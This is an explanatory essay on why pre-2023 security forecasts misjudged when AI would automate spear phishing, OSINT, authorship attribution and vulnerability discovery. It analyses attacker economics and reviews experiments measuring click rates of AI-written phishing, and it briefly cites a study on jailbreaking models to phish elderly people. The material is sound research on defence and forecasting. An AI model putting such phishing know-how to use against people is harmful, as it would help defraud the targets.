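# Why security and privacy experts misjudged how soon AI would enable known attacks

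## The attacks before language models, and how to date a forecast

Phishing, authorship attribution, open-source research on people and the search for software flaws are all older than modern artificial intelligence (AI). People did them by hand, mostly slowly, with some help from ordinary programs. In the years before AI chatbots came into general use at the end of 2022, security and privacy researchers published forecasts of when machines would take over this work. Many of those forecasts were wrong. Some put automation too late, some too early, and some got the date about right for the wrong reason. These errors are hard to understand without knowing what the work involved and what it cost.

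### Which part needed a skilled person

Phishing is the attempt to get a password, money or a click from people by posing as someone they trust. Bulk phishing sends everybody the same message, while spear phishing tailors a message to one person. According to Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a spear phisher has to find a target worth the trouble, study that person's social and professional circle, and then write something plausible within it. Tailored messages succeed much more often. In a 2005 experiment, researchers emailed Indiana University students a link to a fake login page. The resulting paper, *Social Phishing*, reports that 16% entered valid credentials when the message came from a stranger with a university address, and 72% did when it seemed to come from a friend.

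The researchers had found out who was friends with whom by crawling social network sites. This is a small example of open-source intelligence, or OSINT, the gathering and combining of publicly available information about a person or organisation. Gathering it was already easy in 2005, when off-the-shelf tools gave the researchers a database of tens of thousands of relationships. *Automating Cyber Attacks* (Buchanan, Bansemer and colleagues, 2020) described attackers combing search results, social media and technical forums, with software to collect and sort what they found. A person still had to read the material to judge whether two profiles belonged to the same man, or to notice that a job advert and a holiday photo together revealed something.

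Authorship attribution means working out who wrote a text. *Sui Generis* (2024), a paper on Latin authors, defines its simplest form as picking the writer of an unfamiliar text from a list of candidates. The traditional method, stylometry, counts features of style. Very common words work well because writers choose them without thinking, as Nerbonne (2007) explains in *The Exact Analysis of Text*. The classic case is the Federalist Papers, political essays published under a shared pen name in 1787 and 1788. In the mid-twentieth century, two statisticians, Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace, tried to determine whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison wrote each of the disputed essays. They couldn't tell the two men apart by sentence length, which averaged 34.55 words for one and 34.59 for the other. But Hamilton used "upon" about three times in every thousand words, 18 times as often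 as Madison. Time reported when they presented the work that it had taken three years. They had a computer for the statistics but no electronic text, so they cut a printed copy into single words and counted the slips, according to Cook (2025) in *Analyzing the Federalist Papers*.

By 2013 the counting took little effort. That July the *Sunday Times* revealed that J.K. Rowling had written a detective novel, *The Cuckoo's Calling*, as "Robert Galbraith", and in *Rowling and "Galbraith"*, Juola (2013) explained how his software had helped. It compared 11 sections of the novel with one book each by Rowling and three other crime or literary novelists. The results were mixed. Pairs of adjacent words pointed to Rowling in nine sections, but sequences of four characters pointed to Val McDermid in eight. Rowling was the only candidate who came first or second on every test. The method also needed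 a suspect, which the newspaper supplied from an anonymous tip, along with clean electronic texts and sensible comparison authors. "It's simply not feasible to look at every potential author," Juola wrote, as quoted in *The Authorship Algorithm* (James, 2013). Linking a pseudonymous account to a real identity, which researchers call deanonymization, looked harder still, because the candidates can run to millions and the texts are short. Juola told one reader that tweets held too little data.

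Software attacks had a similar division of labour. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code that uses it. For flaws that were already public, tools such as Metasploit offered thousands of ready-made exploits and could match them to a target automatically. To find new flaws, attackers could run a fuzzer, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. A person then had to study each crash, work out whether it came from a real weakness, and write the exploit. As of late 2020, Buchanan and colleagues called that last step "still largely a human-directed endeavor". It is also only one stage of the kill chain, the sequence of steps from reconnaissance to the attacker's final goal.

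### Scale against tailoring

Close to two billion people were using the internet in 2010. Many neglected basic precautions, yet only a small fraction seemed to come to harm in any year. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) offered an economic explanation using two imaginary attackers. Carl runs scalable attacks, such as spam, where attacking twice as many people costs him far less than twice as much. Klara runs targeted attacks, which take effort for every victim, so attacking twice as many people costs her twice as much. Each of them earns N × Y × V, where N is the number of people reached, Y is the share who fall for the attack (the yield), and V is the average value of a victim.

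Herley quantified the gap using a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and brought in about $2,800. If Carl only broke even, the campaign also cost him $2,800. Klara could target 386 people for the same money if she spent an hour on each and valued her time at the minimum wage. Carl therefore sends some 900,000 emails for every person Klara targets. Tailoring raised the yield by a factor of 4.5 in the Indiana experiment, which Herley cites, so on these figures Klara's victims would have to be worth about 200,000 times as much as Carl's for her to match him.

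Carl cannot easily borrow her methods either. On the same figures, personalizing each email pays only if it costs him less than about $0.00002 a message, which rules out human effort. So he attacks everyone crudely, while she looks for the few people who are visibly rich. Most people are safe from her because an hour spent on them would lose money. Herley concludes in the abstract that "most users never experience most attacks".

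All of this depends on how much an hour of Klara's time costs. Slides on the paper from a reading group in Dresden, dated 29 June 2010, end with discussion points that include whether anyone could turn non-scalable attacks into scalable ones.

Herley's later *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* reduces the argument to a condition: the average gain from an attack, counting the failures, must exceed its cost. For a single target, an attack pays when

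success rate × value of a success > cost per target.

A hypothetical attack with a 10% chance of gaining $200 is worth an average of $20 per target. If it takes $50 of skilled labour, the attacker loses an average of $30 each time and soon stops. If a machine can do the same work for $0.50 of computing, the attacker makes an average of $19.50 per target and has an incentive to attack as many people as possible. Even if the machine succeeded less often than a skilled human, the attack would stay profitable until the success rate fell to 0.25%. Anyone who waits for AI to match a skilled human before worrying about this attack is therefore waiting for far more capability than the attack requires.

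However, cost in Herley's condition covers the whole operation, including finding worthwhile victims and turning access into money. Victims are hard to find when they are scarce. If one person in 10,000 is a viable target and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed, he must find an observable trait that is about 500 times as common among viable targets as among everyone else. Turning access into money is also hard, because banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers. Thieves therefore need "money mules", who accept the stolen money and pass it on by a route that nobody can reverse. Herley argues that the supply of mules, not the supply of stolen passwords, limits this kind of theft. A cheaper way of stealing passwords would not change that limit.

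The calculation is a little different for software, because the main expense comes before the first victim. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the profit per victim by the number of victims, then subtracts the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit. An exploit for an application with 10,000 users is probably cheaper to develop than one for an application with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper. Attackers therefore mostly ignored obscure software, even though it was often easier to break.

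An attack can be public knowledge for decades and still hardly ever happen if it costs more than it earns. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) points out that knowing a dog's name may open the occasional bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth. An expert who looked at the record of such attacks would see almost none, year after year, and could easily conclude that they were difficult or that defences were holding. But the record mostly reflects what the attacks cost, so it is no guide to what will happen once that cost falls.

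The argument covers only attackers who want money. Spies have different budgets, and tailored attacks were never rare among them. Buchanan and colleagues cite a 2019 Verizon study in which 78% of attackers in cyber-espionage operations used spear phishing.

### Language models and agents

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A model that can reliably continue an email, a summary or a computer program can in effect write one, and it can also answer questions about a document it is given. Klara's attacks had been expensive because they required this kind of reading and writing for each case. An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as web search or a command line, that works through a task in many steps. For example, an agent can look up the recipient of a deceptive email before drafting it.

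OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020. That November, Buchanan and colleagues noted that it could imitate a particular author's style after seeing a few examples. Models trained specifically on program code followed in 2021, including OpenAI's Codex, which powered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. ChatGPT brought a language model to the general public in November 2022. The label "pre-LLM forecast", for anything published before ChatGPT's release, is slightly loose because forecasters in 2021 could already look at GPT-3, while those in 2018 had nothing like it.

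### Four dates and a probability

"When will AI automate spear phishing?" has at least four answers: the date of first demonstration, when someone shows that it works; the date of affordable use, when the cost rule comes out positive for ordinary targets; the date of adoption, when attackers use it; and the date of measurable harm, when the effect shows up in losses or incident counts. These dates can be years apart.

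A third case, from Carlini and colleagues, falls between the first two. In May 2025 they published the results of searching half a million emails from the energy company Enron for passwords and other secrets. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, with a precision (the share of its guesses that were right) just under 70%. A language model found over 600, with a precision above 95%. The demonstration clearly succeeded, but the conventional tool cost $1.50 to run over the whole collection, while the cheapest language models cost $60 to $100. Whether the extra passwords justified the expense depended on what a thief could get for them. If checking the results cost nothing, the thief would break even at about 40 cents a password.

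Whether a forecast looks too early or too late can depend on whether it is compared with the date an attack was first demonstrated or the date it was adopted. Suppose someone had predicted in 2015 that machines would be doing spear phishing by 2018. In 2016 researchers published SNAP_R, a program that wrote tweets aimed at individual users, and 66% of the recipients in a small trial clicked the link in the tweet. The forecast was two years too late for the first demonstration but too early for adoption, since Buchanan and colleagues still described spear phishing as "a largely manual process" in 2020.

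The later dates are also harder to establish. A demonstration usually has a paper with a publication date, whereas victims often keep quiet. None of the Indiana students who posted comments after the 2005 experiment admitted to having fallen for the message, though most of those who received the "friend" version had. The researchers suspected that surveys understate phishing for the same reason. Herley notes that widely quoted estimates of the cost of cybercrime have turned out to be wrong by orders of magnitude.

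A forecast needs an event, a date and a probability before anyone can score it. *Social Phishing* called it "inevitable" that future phishing would make more use of context about the victim. That was a reasonable expectation, but without a date it could never be proved wrong. A version that could be scored might give a 30% probability that, by the end of 2022, a published experiment will show a program choosing targets, researching them and writing the messages without human editing, and that at least as many people will click as with messages written by human experts.

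A forecast with all three parts is easy to score. The usual method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Someone who gave 90% to an event that then happened scores 0.01, and someone who gave it 10% scores 0.81. A single bad score may be bad luck, since events with a 10% chance do happen one time in ten, but a run of bad scores is much harder to attribute to chance.

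Few of the pre-LLM forecasts have all three parts. Brundage and colleagues, for instance, considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. That gives a rough date, but they offered their scenarios as illustrations and said these were not "definitive forecasts".

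## What forecasts from 2017 to 2022 said about timing

### Attacks within a year

The boldest forecasts of these years came from polls by companies that sold AI-based defences. In July 2017 one such company, Cylance, questioned 100 people at Black Hat USA, a large security conference. Under a heading about the next 12 months, Cylance's *Black Hat Attendees See AI as Double-Edged Sword* (2017) reported that 62% saw a "high possibility" that hackers could use AI for offensive purposes. Cylance stated the result more strongly at the top of the same post, writing that 62% believed AI "will be used for cyberattacks in the coming year".

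In February 2018, Brundage and colleagues repeated the stronger version, that hackers would use AI, as a sign that experts expected such attacks soon. But a person could easily reject that claim and still accept that hackers were able to use AI. This ability was hard to deny, since SNAP_R, the program that wrote tweets aimed at individual users, had been public for a year, but hackers might not bother to use AI. The attendees had more ordinary worries about their own organisations, with 39% mainly concerned about keeping operating systems up to date. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosec Pros*, a news report on the poll, noted that Cylance sold AI-based protection.

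Forrester Consulting ran the other poll, which Darktrace, a security company that sells AI-based defences, commissioned in November 2019, according to MIT Technology Review's *More on offensive AI*. *The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations* (Mirsky, Demontis and colleagues, 2021) dates the survey to 2020 and reports that 49% of 102 organisations expected offensive AI within 12 months. In Darktrace's *88% of Security Leaders Say Supercharged AI Attacks are Inevitable*, the forecast was that "the industry" would see these attacks in the next year. CybersecAsia, a trade publication, wrote that the attacks would become visible to the public. The difference matters because victims often keep quiet. If criminals had used AI in 2020 and only a few security firms had noticed, the forecast would be right as Darktrace worded it but wrong as CybersecAsia did.

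It is also unclear what would have counted as an AI attack. Buchanan and colleagues describe a criminal who obtained $243,000 in 2019 by cloning the voice of an energy company's chief executive. If that fraud counts, an AI attack had already happened before Forrester's results came out.

The 49% is the share of respondents who expected an attack within the year, not the probability of one. That share reveals little about how confident any of them were. If half of a group put the chance of an attack at 60% and the other half put it at 40%, about half would say they expected one. The result would be the same if half were certain an attack was coming and half were certain it wasn't. The figure does show that about half the respondents did not predict an attack within the year, which is easy to miss under a headline about inevitability.

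A later survey for Darktrace included no timeframe for AI-powered attacks. MIT Technology Review's research arm questioned more than 300 executives around the turn of 2021. Darktrace's *Study by MIT Technology Review Finds Businesses Expect Offensive AI* (2021) reported as its main finding that 96% were preparing for such attacks, but executives can prepare for attacks without predicting when they will happen.

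### Plausible within five years

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017. Brundage and his 25 co-authors came from universities, think tanks, OpenAI, the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and the security company Endgame. They asked which properties of AI matter for security, then wrote scenarios set in the five years to February 2023. They did not use a survey or a model to estimate dates.

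Citing Herley's 2010 paper, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) argued that AI would ease the trade-off between attacking many people and tailoring each attack. More people would be able to attack, they would attack more often, and they would target people previously not worth attacking. An attacker might not need to speak the victim's language.

The scenarios for digital attacks covered much of what later happened, in some detail. Software would use a victim's online information to write emails in the style of a real contact and send them from an address that looked like the contact's. Chatbots would hold longer conversations and "perhaps eventually" appear as another person in a video call. Criminals would automate routine work, such as negotiating with ransomware victims, and would pick targets by estimating their wealth from their online behaviour. AI would also use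 patterns in old software vulnerabilities to find new ones and write exploits faster.

Two short stories show how far the authors expected automation to go. In one, an AI system works out from public information that Jackie, who manages a security robot, loves model trains, and it picks an advert for a train sale as bait. A freelancer then builds the exploit, so a human still does the technical work. In the other, neural networks improve fuzzers, which well-defended companies and governments first use to protect themselves. Criminals adopt them "after a year or two" and infect hundreds of millions of devices, demanding €300 from each owner. That lag is one of the few numbers in the document about how quickly attackers would catch up, although it comes from fiction.

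The authors cautioned that some of the scenarios might not be technically possible in five years, and that others might be possible and still not happen. This was honest, but it meant that hardly any outcome could prove a scenario wrong. If nobody had automated spear phishing by 2023, for example, that would have been consistent with the caveat.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) gave firmer forecasts outside its scenarios. It said there was no known, publicly documented AI-based attack, but that attacks using machine learning were likely "soon, if they have not done so already". It also said investigators would struggle to tell whether an attack had used AI, human labour or simple automation. On when hacking tools might outperform people, it said "perhaps not for some time".

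They also offered a rule of thumb for which tasks AI would master early. A task is promising if it can be simulated exactly, if it gives quick signals of progress, if there is plenty of recorded human performance to learn from, or if it doesn't require common sense. Finding software flaws looks promising by this rule, because a tester can run a program millions of times and a crash is an immediate signal. Piecing together a stranger's life from scattered posts looks much less promising. They did not use the rule to predict dates, though, and they warned against expecting significant near-term progress on any particular task.

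### The near term and the medium term

The next two documents came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Both are subtitled "Hype and Reality" and were meant to lower expectations.

In November 2020, Buchanan and colleagues examined what machine learning would add to the automation attackers already had at each step of the kill chain. They often concluded that it would add little. NotPetya, a piece of Russian malware, had caused billions of dollars of damage in 2017 using a known vulnerability and a common password-stealing tool, and its makers would have gained little from AI. The researchers therefore expected fewer attackers to adopt machine learning than many people thought.

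They also saw a lack of data as a practical obstacle. To imitate a company's internal emails, they reasoned, an attacker would need a collection of them, but he would have to break in to get it, and by then he might no longer need the imitation. Another obstacle was that few people understood both machine learning and hacking. They acknowledged that this could change quickly if someone packaged the technology into tools that anyone could use.

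Spear phishing was the main exception. They called it well suited to "very near-term" use of machine learning, and thought attackers would want the technology even if it removed only 80% of the work of writing an email. Yet a few lines later they wrote that the technology "could someday" produce convincing campaigns. A reader in 2020 could have expected automated spear phishing the following year or a decade later.

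They were less sure about software flaws. They wrote that machine learning seemed "poised to help" find them, but that this was "a matter of continued debate" and people would always have a significant role. They expected the largest effects over the medium to long term to come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Such a program might eventually plan its own route through a network, but they could not predict when.

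The authors had good reason to be careful about saying "not soon". Some experts had thought a computer was ten years away from beating the best human players at the board game Go, and it took less than two. Observers then predicted that the video game StarCraft II would take five years, and a program reached grandmaster level 18 months later. The authors therefore thought it "imprudent to rule out" a usable reinforcement learning system for attackers within the next few years. They expected the big change in the medium to long term, but would not have been surprised to see it much sooner.

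Musser and Garriott looked at the same technology from the defender's side in *Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (June 2021). Musser had also worked on the 2020 study. They reviewed academic research on preventing, detecting and responding to attacks, and concluded that the gains would be "incremental rather than transformative". They would consider machine learning transformative only if it lastingly reduced the number of threats that need a human response or meaningfully changed how defenders work.

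Much of Musser and Garriott's caution came from the experiments they reviewed. Researchers had trained programs to probe networks for weaknesses, but mostly on simulated networks of about ten machines, and the computing power needed rose steeply as the networks grew. In 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA had held a contest for programs that find and repair software flaws by themselves. The winner, Mayhem, used no machine learning to find flaws. Musser and Garriott reported that experts disagreed about whether a new contest would go differently, but they rated the potential of newer AI to transform fuzzing as medium to high.

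Their firmest statement on timing was that a tool able to automate "entire swathes" of cybersecurity work was a remote possibility in the near to medium term. They also expected machine learning to make social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up access, more effective "in the near future". But they called their conclusions "preliminary, not predictive", and most of the cautious ones held only if no major breakthrough occurred. That condition makes them hard to test, because if AI transformed the field sooner than expected, a defender of the forecast could say that a breakthrough must have occurred. They gave one example of such a breakthrough, a much more efficient way to simulate complicated networks, but no general definition.

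### A threat score without a date

For a paper published at the end of June 2021, Mirsky and colleagues questioned far fewer people than the pollsters had, but in much more detail. They collected 33 ways an attacker could use or exploit AI from the research literature, then put 204 questions to 22 experts in both AI and security, half from universities and half from companies and government agencies. They calculated a margin of error of about 20%, though such a figure strictly applies only to a random sample.

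For each capability the experts gave four ratings from 1 to 7, which the authors rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

- P, profit, is how much an attacker gains by using AI instead of other methods, supposing the tool already exists.
- A, achievability, is how easy it is for the attacker to build, train, test and use the tool.
- D, defeatability, is how easily a defender can detect or prevent the attack.
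- H, harm, is how much damage the attack can do.

The threat score combines them:

T = H × ((P + A) / 2) / D

The average of P and A represents the attacker's motivation. Dividing it by D gives the risk, and multiplying the risk by H gives the threat. For an attack with P = 0.8, A = 0.6, D = 0.5 and H = 0.9, the motivation is 0.7, the risk is 1.4 and the threat is 1.26. Any threat score above 1 counted as significant, so this attack qualifies. If defenders improved until D reached 0.7, the score would fall to 0.9 and the attack would no longer qualify.

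None of the four variables measures timing. An expert who rates achievability highly is judging how hard an attack is, and may have no view on when criminals will use it. The formula also differs from Herley's rule that an attack must earn more than it costs. Because it averages profit and achievability, a very profitable attack that nobody can build (P = 1, A = 0) still gets a motivation score of 0.5. This was deliberate, on the reasoning that some attackers might try anyway. The score is therefore suited to ranking what to worry about, but is a poor guide to which attacks will happen first.

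Impersonation came first among the 32 capabilities in the published ranking, mainly because of deepfakes, which are AI-made imitations of a person's voice or face. Spear phishing came second and the theft of an organisation's own AI models third. OSINT mining was 10th, vulnerability detection 12th, and activity tracking, which included following a person across social media sites, 24th. The paper gives the number of significant threats as 24 in one place and 23 in another.

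The top ten threats chosen by experts from industry and academia had only three in common. Both groups ranked impersonation second, and spear phishing and model theft third and fourth, though not necessarily in the same order. Industry ranked reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its finished form) first, while academics chose biometric spoofing, such as fooling a fingerprint reader. Industry also ranked vulnerability detection ninth, and academics ranked the mining of open-source intelligence (OSINT) fifth. Beyond the three shared threats, an organisation planning its defences would have had quite different priorities depending on which group it asked.

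The paper's views on timing come from the authors' discussion, not from the ratings. They expected more incidents involving AI over "the next few years", but only at the beginning and end of an attack, for example in reconnaissance or in tampering with records. They expected phishing to become more common and more dangerous as people and bots learned to make convincing deepfake calls. They thought AI would struggle with the stage in between, moving through a victim's network, because it could not yet learn effectively on its own and an attacker could not train it on a network he had never seen. They therefore did not expect botnets (groups of hijacked computers) that could deal with complex systems autonomously "in the near future". They also thought large models would be conspicuous if run inside the victim's network.

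### Two years, five years and after

The clearest timetable is in a study that Finland's national communications agency, Traficom, commissioned from the security company WithSecure and published on 13 December 2022. The study appeared about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, so it narrowly misses the definition of a pre-LLM forecast. Its outlook is still closer to that of the earlier documents, since its example of a powerful text generator is GPT-3.

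In *The security threat of AI-enabled cyberattacks* (2022), Aksela, Marchal and colleagues sorted attacks by when attackers were likely to use them. Of the four dates, they were forecasting adoption. They judged each attack by whether the technology was ready, the data existed, and attackers had the skills and motive.

The experts expected attackers to use AI for social engineering and stealing login details within two years. These uses included impersonation, spear phishing, choosing targets, creating fake online personas and guessing passwords. Attackers could develop the tools on their own computers, with time to experiment and data from social media. They could also adapt legitimate products. For example, a voice assistant could be used to impersonate people, and an advertising system that profiles customers could be used to find gullible victims.

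Information gathering, including mining open-source intelligence (OSINT), was expected to be two to five years away, because programs often could not tell which information mattered and attackers had no legitimate tools they could easily repurpose for the job. Narrower searches, such as tracking a known person, might arrive sooner.

They also expected AI to enable vulnerability discovery, automated attack campaigns and techniques for evading detection in two to five years. Good data on software flaws was scarce, but they added that attackers might use AI to find vulnerabilities "sooner rather than later". Companies wanted AI to find bugs so that they could fix them, and attackers could use whatever those companies built.

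The authors thought that self-planned campaigns and autonomous malware, such as intelligent worms, were unlikely "any time soon" and would take more than five years to appear, if they ever did. They argued that a program could not learn by trial and error inside a victim's network, because its mistakes would trip alarms or crash the system, and that capable models were too big to hide in malware. They also thought that AI generators struggled to produce valid computer code, although GitHub Copilot had by then been writing code for programmers for over a year.

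Most of these obstacles apply to AI that travels inside the malware. An attacker could instead keep the model on his own servers and have it send commands from there. A campaign run that way might count as self-planned without any autonomous malware, so the two halves of this forecast need separate scores.

Aksela and colleagues also predicted that states would be the first to use AI in attacks, because they had the money and the experts. They thought states were probably already using it for reconnaissance, though there was little evidence of real AI-enabled attacks apart from impersonation. They expected criminals to follow, and the attacks to become more widespread among less skilled attackers within five years. But this might take longer, because criminals had little reason to change as long as ordinary attacks kept working.

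This timetable resembles the views of Mirsky and colleagues, but the two forecasts were not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. The Finnish study took its main classes of AI attack from their paper and gave much the same reasons for expecting AI to help most in the early stages.

### Which forecasts can be scored

Authorship attribution is missing from the Finnish timetable and from the ranking by Mirsky and colleagues. Musser and Garriott mentioned it in passing as a demonstrated use of machine learning, and thought it might "soon" help to group pieces of malicious code by programmer. Mirsky and colleagues likewise treated tracing people across social media as an existing ability. Neither paper gives a date by which such methods would work cheaply on millions of short, anonymous posts. These documents are about attacks on organisations, whereas those most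 at risk from authorship attribution are usually individuals who write under pseudonyms.

Converting the forecasts to calendar dates makes the other gaps easier to see. "Near term" and "near future" have no end date, so nobody can say when a forecast that uses them has failed. "Plausible within five years" sets a time limit but describes only what could happen. That forecast would be wrong if the attack proved technically impossible within five years, but not if it was possible and attackers didn't use it.

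Even the Finnish forecasts don't give probabilities, so readers would have to guess them to calculate a Brier score. If the event happens, a forecast of "likely" scores 0.16 if it meant 60% and 0.01 if it meant 90%. The table notes where these forecasts can still be marked early, late or about right.

| Attack | Source | Expected timing | Calendar date | Can it be scored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any attack using AI | Cylance poll | Within 12 months | July 2018 | Only after choosing between "could" and "will" |
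| Any attack using AI | Forrester poll | Within 12 months | Late 2020 or early 2021 | Only after defining the event |
| Spear phishing | Brundage and colleagues | Plausible within 5 years | February 2023 | For possibility, not for use |
| Spear phishing | Buchanan and colleagues | "Very near-term" | None | No |
| Social engineering, including spear phishing | Aksela and colleagues | Within 2 years | December 2024 | Yes |
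| Authorship attribution | Musser and Garriott | Already shown | None | No |
| OSINT mining | Aksela and colleagues | 2 to 5 years | December 2024 to December 2027 | Yes |
| Vulnerability discovery | Brundage and colleagues | Plausible within 5 years | February 2023 | For possibility, not for use |
| Vulnerability discovery | Buchanan and colleagues | "Poised to help", but debated | None | No |
| Vulnerability discovery | Aksela and colleagues | 2 to 5 years, perhaps sooner | December 2024 to December 2027 | Yes, though "sooner" excuses an early arrival |
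| Planning attacks by reinforcement learning | Buchanan and colleagues | Medium to long term, possibly a few years | None | No |
| Autonomous botnets | Mirsky and colleagues | Not in the near future | None | No |
| Self-planned campaigns and autonomous malware | Aksela and colleagues | After 5 years | After December 2027 | Yes, an earlier arrival would refute it |

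## Phishing

### Tweets first, then emails

Two researchers at the security company ZeroFOX created SNAP_R in 2016. *Weaponizing data science for social engineering* (Seymour and Tully, 2016) explains that the program picked Twitter users who looked valuable or easy to fool, took a topic from their recent posts, and used a neural network to write each of them a tweet with a link. In tests on 90 users, between 30% and 66% clicked.

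The researchers compared this with 5% to 14% for bulk phishing and 45% for large-scale manual spear phishing. But those figures came from other studies, with different messages and recipients, and SNAP_R was designed to choose promising targets. The trial showed that a program could get strangers to click, but not that it was as good at this as a person.

Twitter also made this easier. Tweets were limited to 140 characters, readers were used to broken English, and almost every link was shortened, which hid its destination. An earlier program, Honey-Phish, had tried the same thing by email on phishers and got 2 responses from 41 messages. Seymour and Tully thought its English was noticeably different from a person's.

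AI-written phishing emails became realistic with GPT-3. A team from Singapore's Government Technology Agency combined it with a commercial service that infers people's personalities from their public profiles. Neither product was made for phishing, and companies used such personality services for sales and recruitment. The team tested the combination in three authorised exercises, described in *Turing in a Box* (Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2021). The first stage was mass phishing, with 152 targets for the AI-written emails and 152 for the human-written ones. In the second stage, the team sent tailored AI-written emails to people who had proved susceptible in the first.

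In August 2021, SC Media reported the team's claim that the AI had "significantly outperformed" manual work in two of the three exercises. This is weak evidence about spear phishing, because the second stage had only 17 targets and no human-written emails for comparison. The team had dropped those emails because they did so poorly in the first stage.

According to Schneier on Security's *Using AI to Scale Spear Phishing* (2021), the researchers thought the emails sounded "weirdly human". The emails still needed editing, and the researchers called the first outputs "impressive but unreliable". One email correctly cited Singapore's data protection law but asked for a reply by a date in 2018.

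### Catching up with human experts

Two years later, one person without a formal background in cybersecurity could do most of this in a few hours. In *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models*, Hazell (2023) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write individual emails to more than 600 British Members of Parliament, based on their Wikipedia pages. When he compared models on a single MP, GPT-3 produced a vague request to open a document about the economy, while GPT-4 mentioned the MP's languages and trade-union family. Hazell didn't send any of the emails, so his study is evidence about their cost and plausibility but not about how often recipients would click.

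The first click rates for GPT-4's phishing emails were unimpressive. Heiding (2023) and four co-authors sent phishing emails to 112 people. Generic emails got 19% to 28% of recipients to click, GPT-4's got 30% to 44%, and emails that people wrote using a set of psychological rules got 69% to 79%. A forecaster who looked only at this experiment could reasonably have concluded that AI would not replace human phishers for a while.

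That conclusion would have been out of date after about a year. In late 2024, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested a tool that researched each target on the web, wrote an email and sent it without human help. They divided 101 people, mostly recruited around universities, into four groups. The click rates were 12% for an ordinary phishing email, 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for the automated tool, and 56% when a person could correct the tool's work.

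It is tempting to read this as proof that AI had matched human spear phishers, but the comparison was easier than it sounds. The human experts wrote one email about research jobs and sent it to everyone in their group, while the tool wrote a different email for each person. The experiment therefore compared individual tailoring by AI with group tailoring by people. The groups were also small. With about 25 people in each, the true difference between human and AI emails could have been more than 20 percentage points in either direction. (The paper appeared in a journal in June 2026, as Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, with the same participants and click rates, so it isn't a replication.)

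The largest test of tailored emails, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026), gave a less favorable result. It covered 7,741 employees of a German university as part of the university's regular security training. The researchers found public information linked to the email addresses of about half the staff. Of these, 3,310 were assigned AI-tailored emails, and 100 chosen at random were assigned emails that a senior phishing researcher tailored by hand, using the same kind of sources. Everyone else got a generic message.

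About 10% of people clicked on the AI-tailored emails, compared with roughly 4% for generic emails, whether written by a person or an AI. The researcher's emails had a 24% click rate. Only 99 of those arrived, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

The two results on whether AI matched human experts in 2024 are less contradictory than they look. Czybik and colleagues used small open models on their own hardware, partly for privacy, and these were much weaker than the best commercial models. In a small side trial, ChatGPT wrote better profiles of the targets. The human expert in their study was also stronger than the one in the other experiment, because he or she tailored every email to its recipient. Neither experiment compared a leading model with a skilled person who tailored every email, so full parity remains unproven. The university had also warned its staff that a phishing exercise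 was coming, which probably lowered all the click rates.

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers. Twelve volunteers clicked, which is 11% of the people but 4.5% of the emails. The trial included no human-written emails, so it can't show whether AI made the volunteers more vulnerable.

| Experiment | People | AI-written | Written by human experts | Generic phishing |
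|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seymour and Tully, 2016 | 90 | 30–66% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Heiding, 2023 | 112 | 30–44% | 69–79% | 19–28% |
| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | 101 | 54% | 54%, one email for the group | 12% |
| Heiding and Lermen, 2025 | 108 | 11% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Czybik and colleagues, 2026 | 7,741 | 10% | 24% | About 4% |

Only the differences within a row mean much, because a student who has signed up for a gift card is a very different target from a university employee who has just had a security briefing.

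### Writing, research and conversation

Forecasts often treated automated spear phishing as a single ability. It takes at least three, and they arrived at different times.

Writing was the first part of phishing that AI could do. A program could write a passable tweet in 2016 and a passable email in 2021, if someone checked it. Heiding's team graded their AI-written emails in 2023 and 2024, which helps date when that checking became unnecessary. They would have sent 25% of the 2023 emails unchanged, and the rest needed work to make them credible or relevant. In 2024 they would have sent 71% unchanged, and nearly all the others needed only small changes of wording. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger test of messages that don't need individual tailoring. About 9,000 people at a large university were sent phishing emails that appeared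 to come from inside the organisation. The AI-written emails worked as well as those by communications professionals, according to the summary in *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026).

Research on the target took longer to automate. SNAP_R mostly looked for words that a user repeated. The Singapore team and Hazell had models interpret profiles or pages that people had chosen. Only the 2024 tool searched the web, decided which pages were about the right person and wrote a profile. It produced accurate and useful profiles for 88% of the targets and described the wrong person for 4%. The test was slightly easy because participants had given their affiliation and field when they signed up.

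More information about a target doesn't always make a phishing email more effective. Czybik and colleagues found that the people with the most public information were the least likely to click on AI-tailored messages. When the models had a lot of material, they paraphrased it and drifted off topic, so the emails contained fewer specific details. Such details do seem to help. In the 2024 experiment, Heiding and colleagues asked people why they had trusted or distrusted an email. In about 40% of the responses to the AI emails, people said that the personal details had made them trust the email more, compared with about 20% for the human experts' email.

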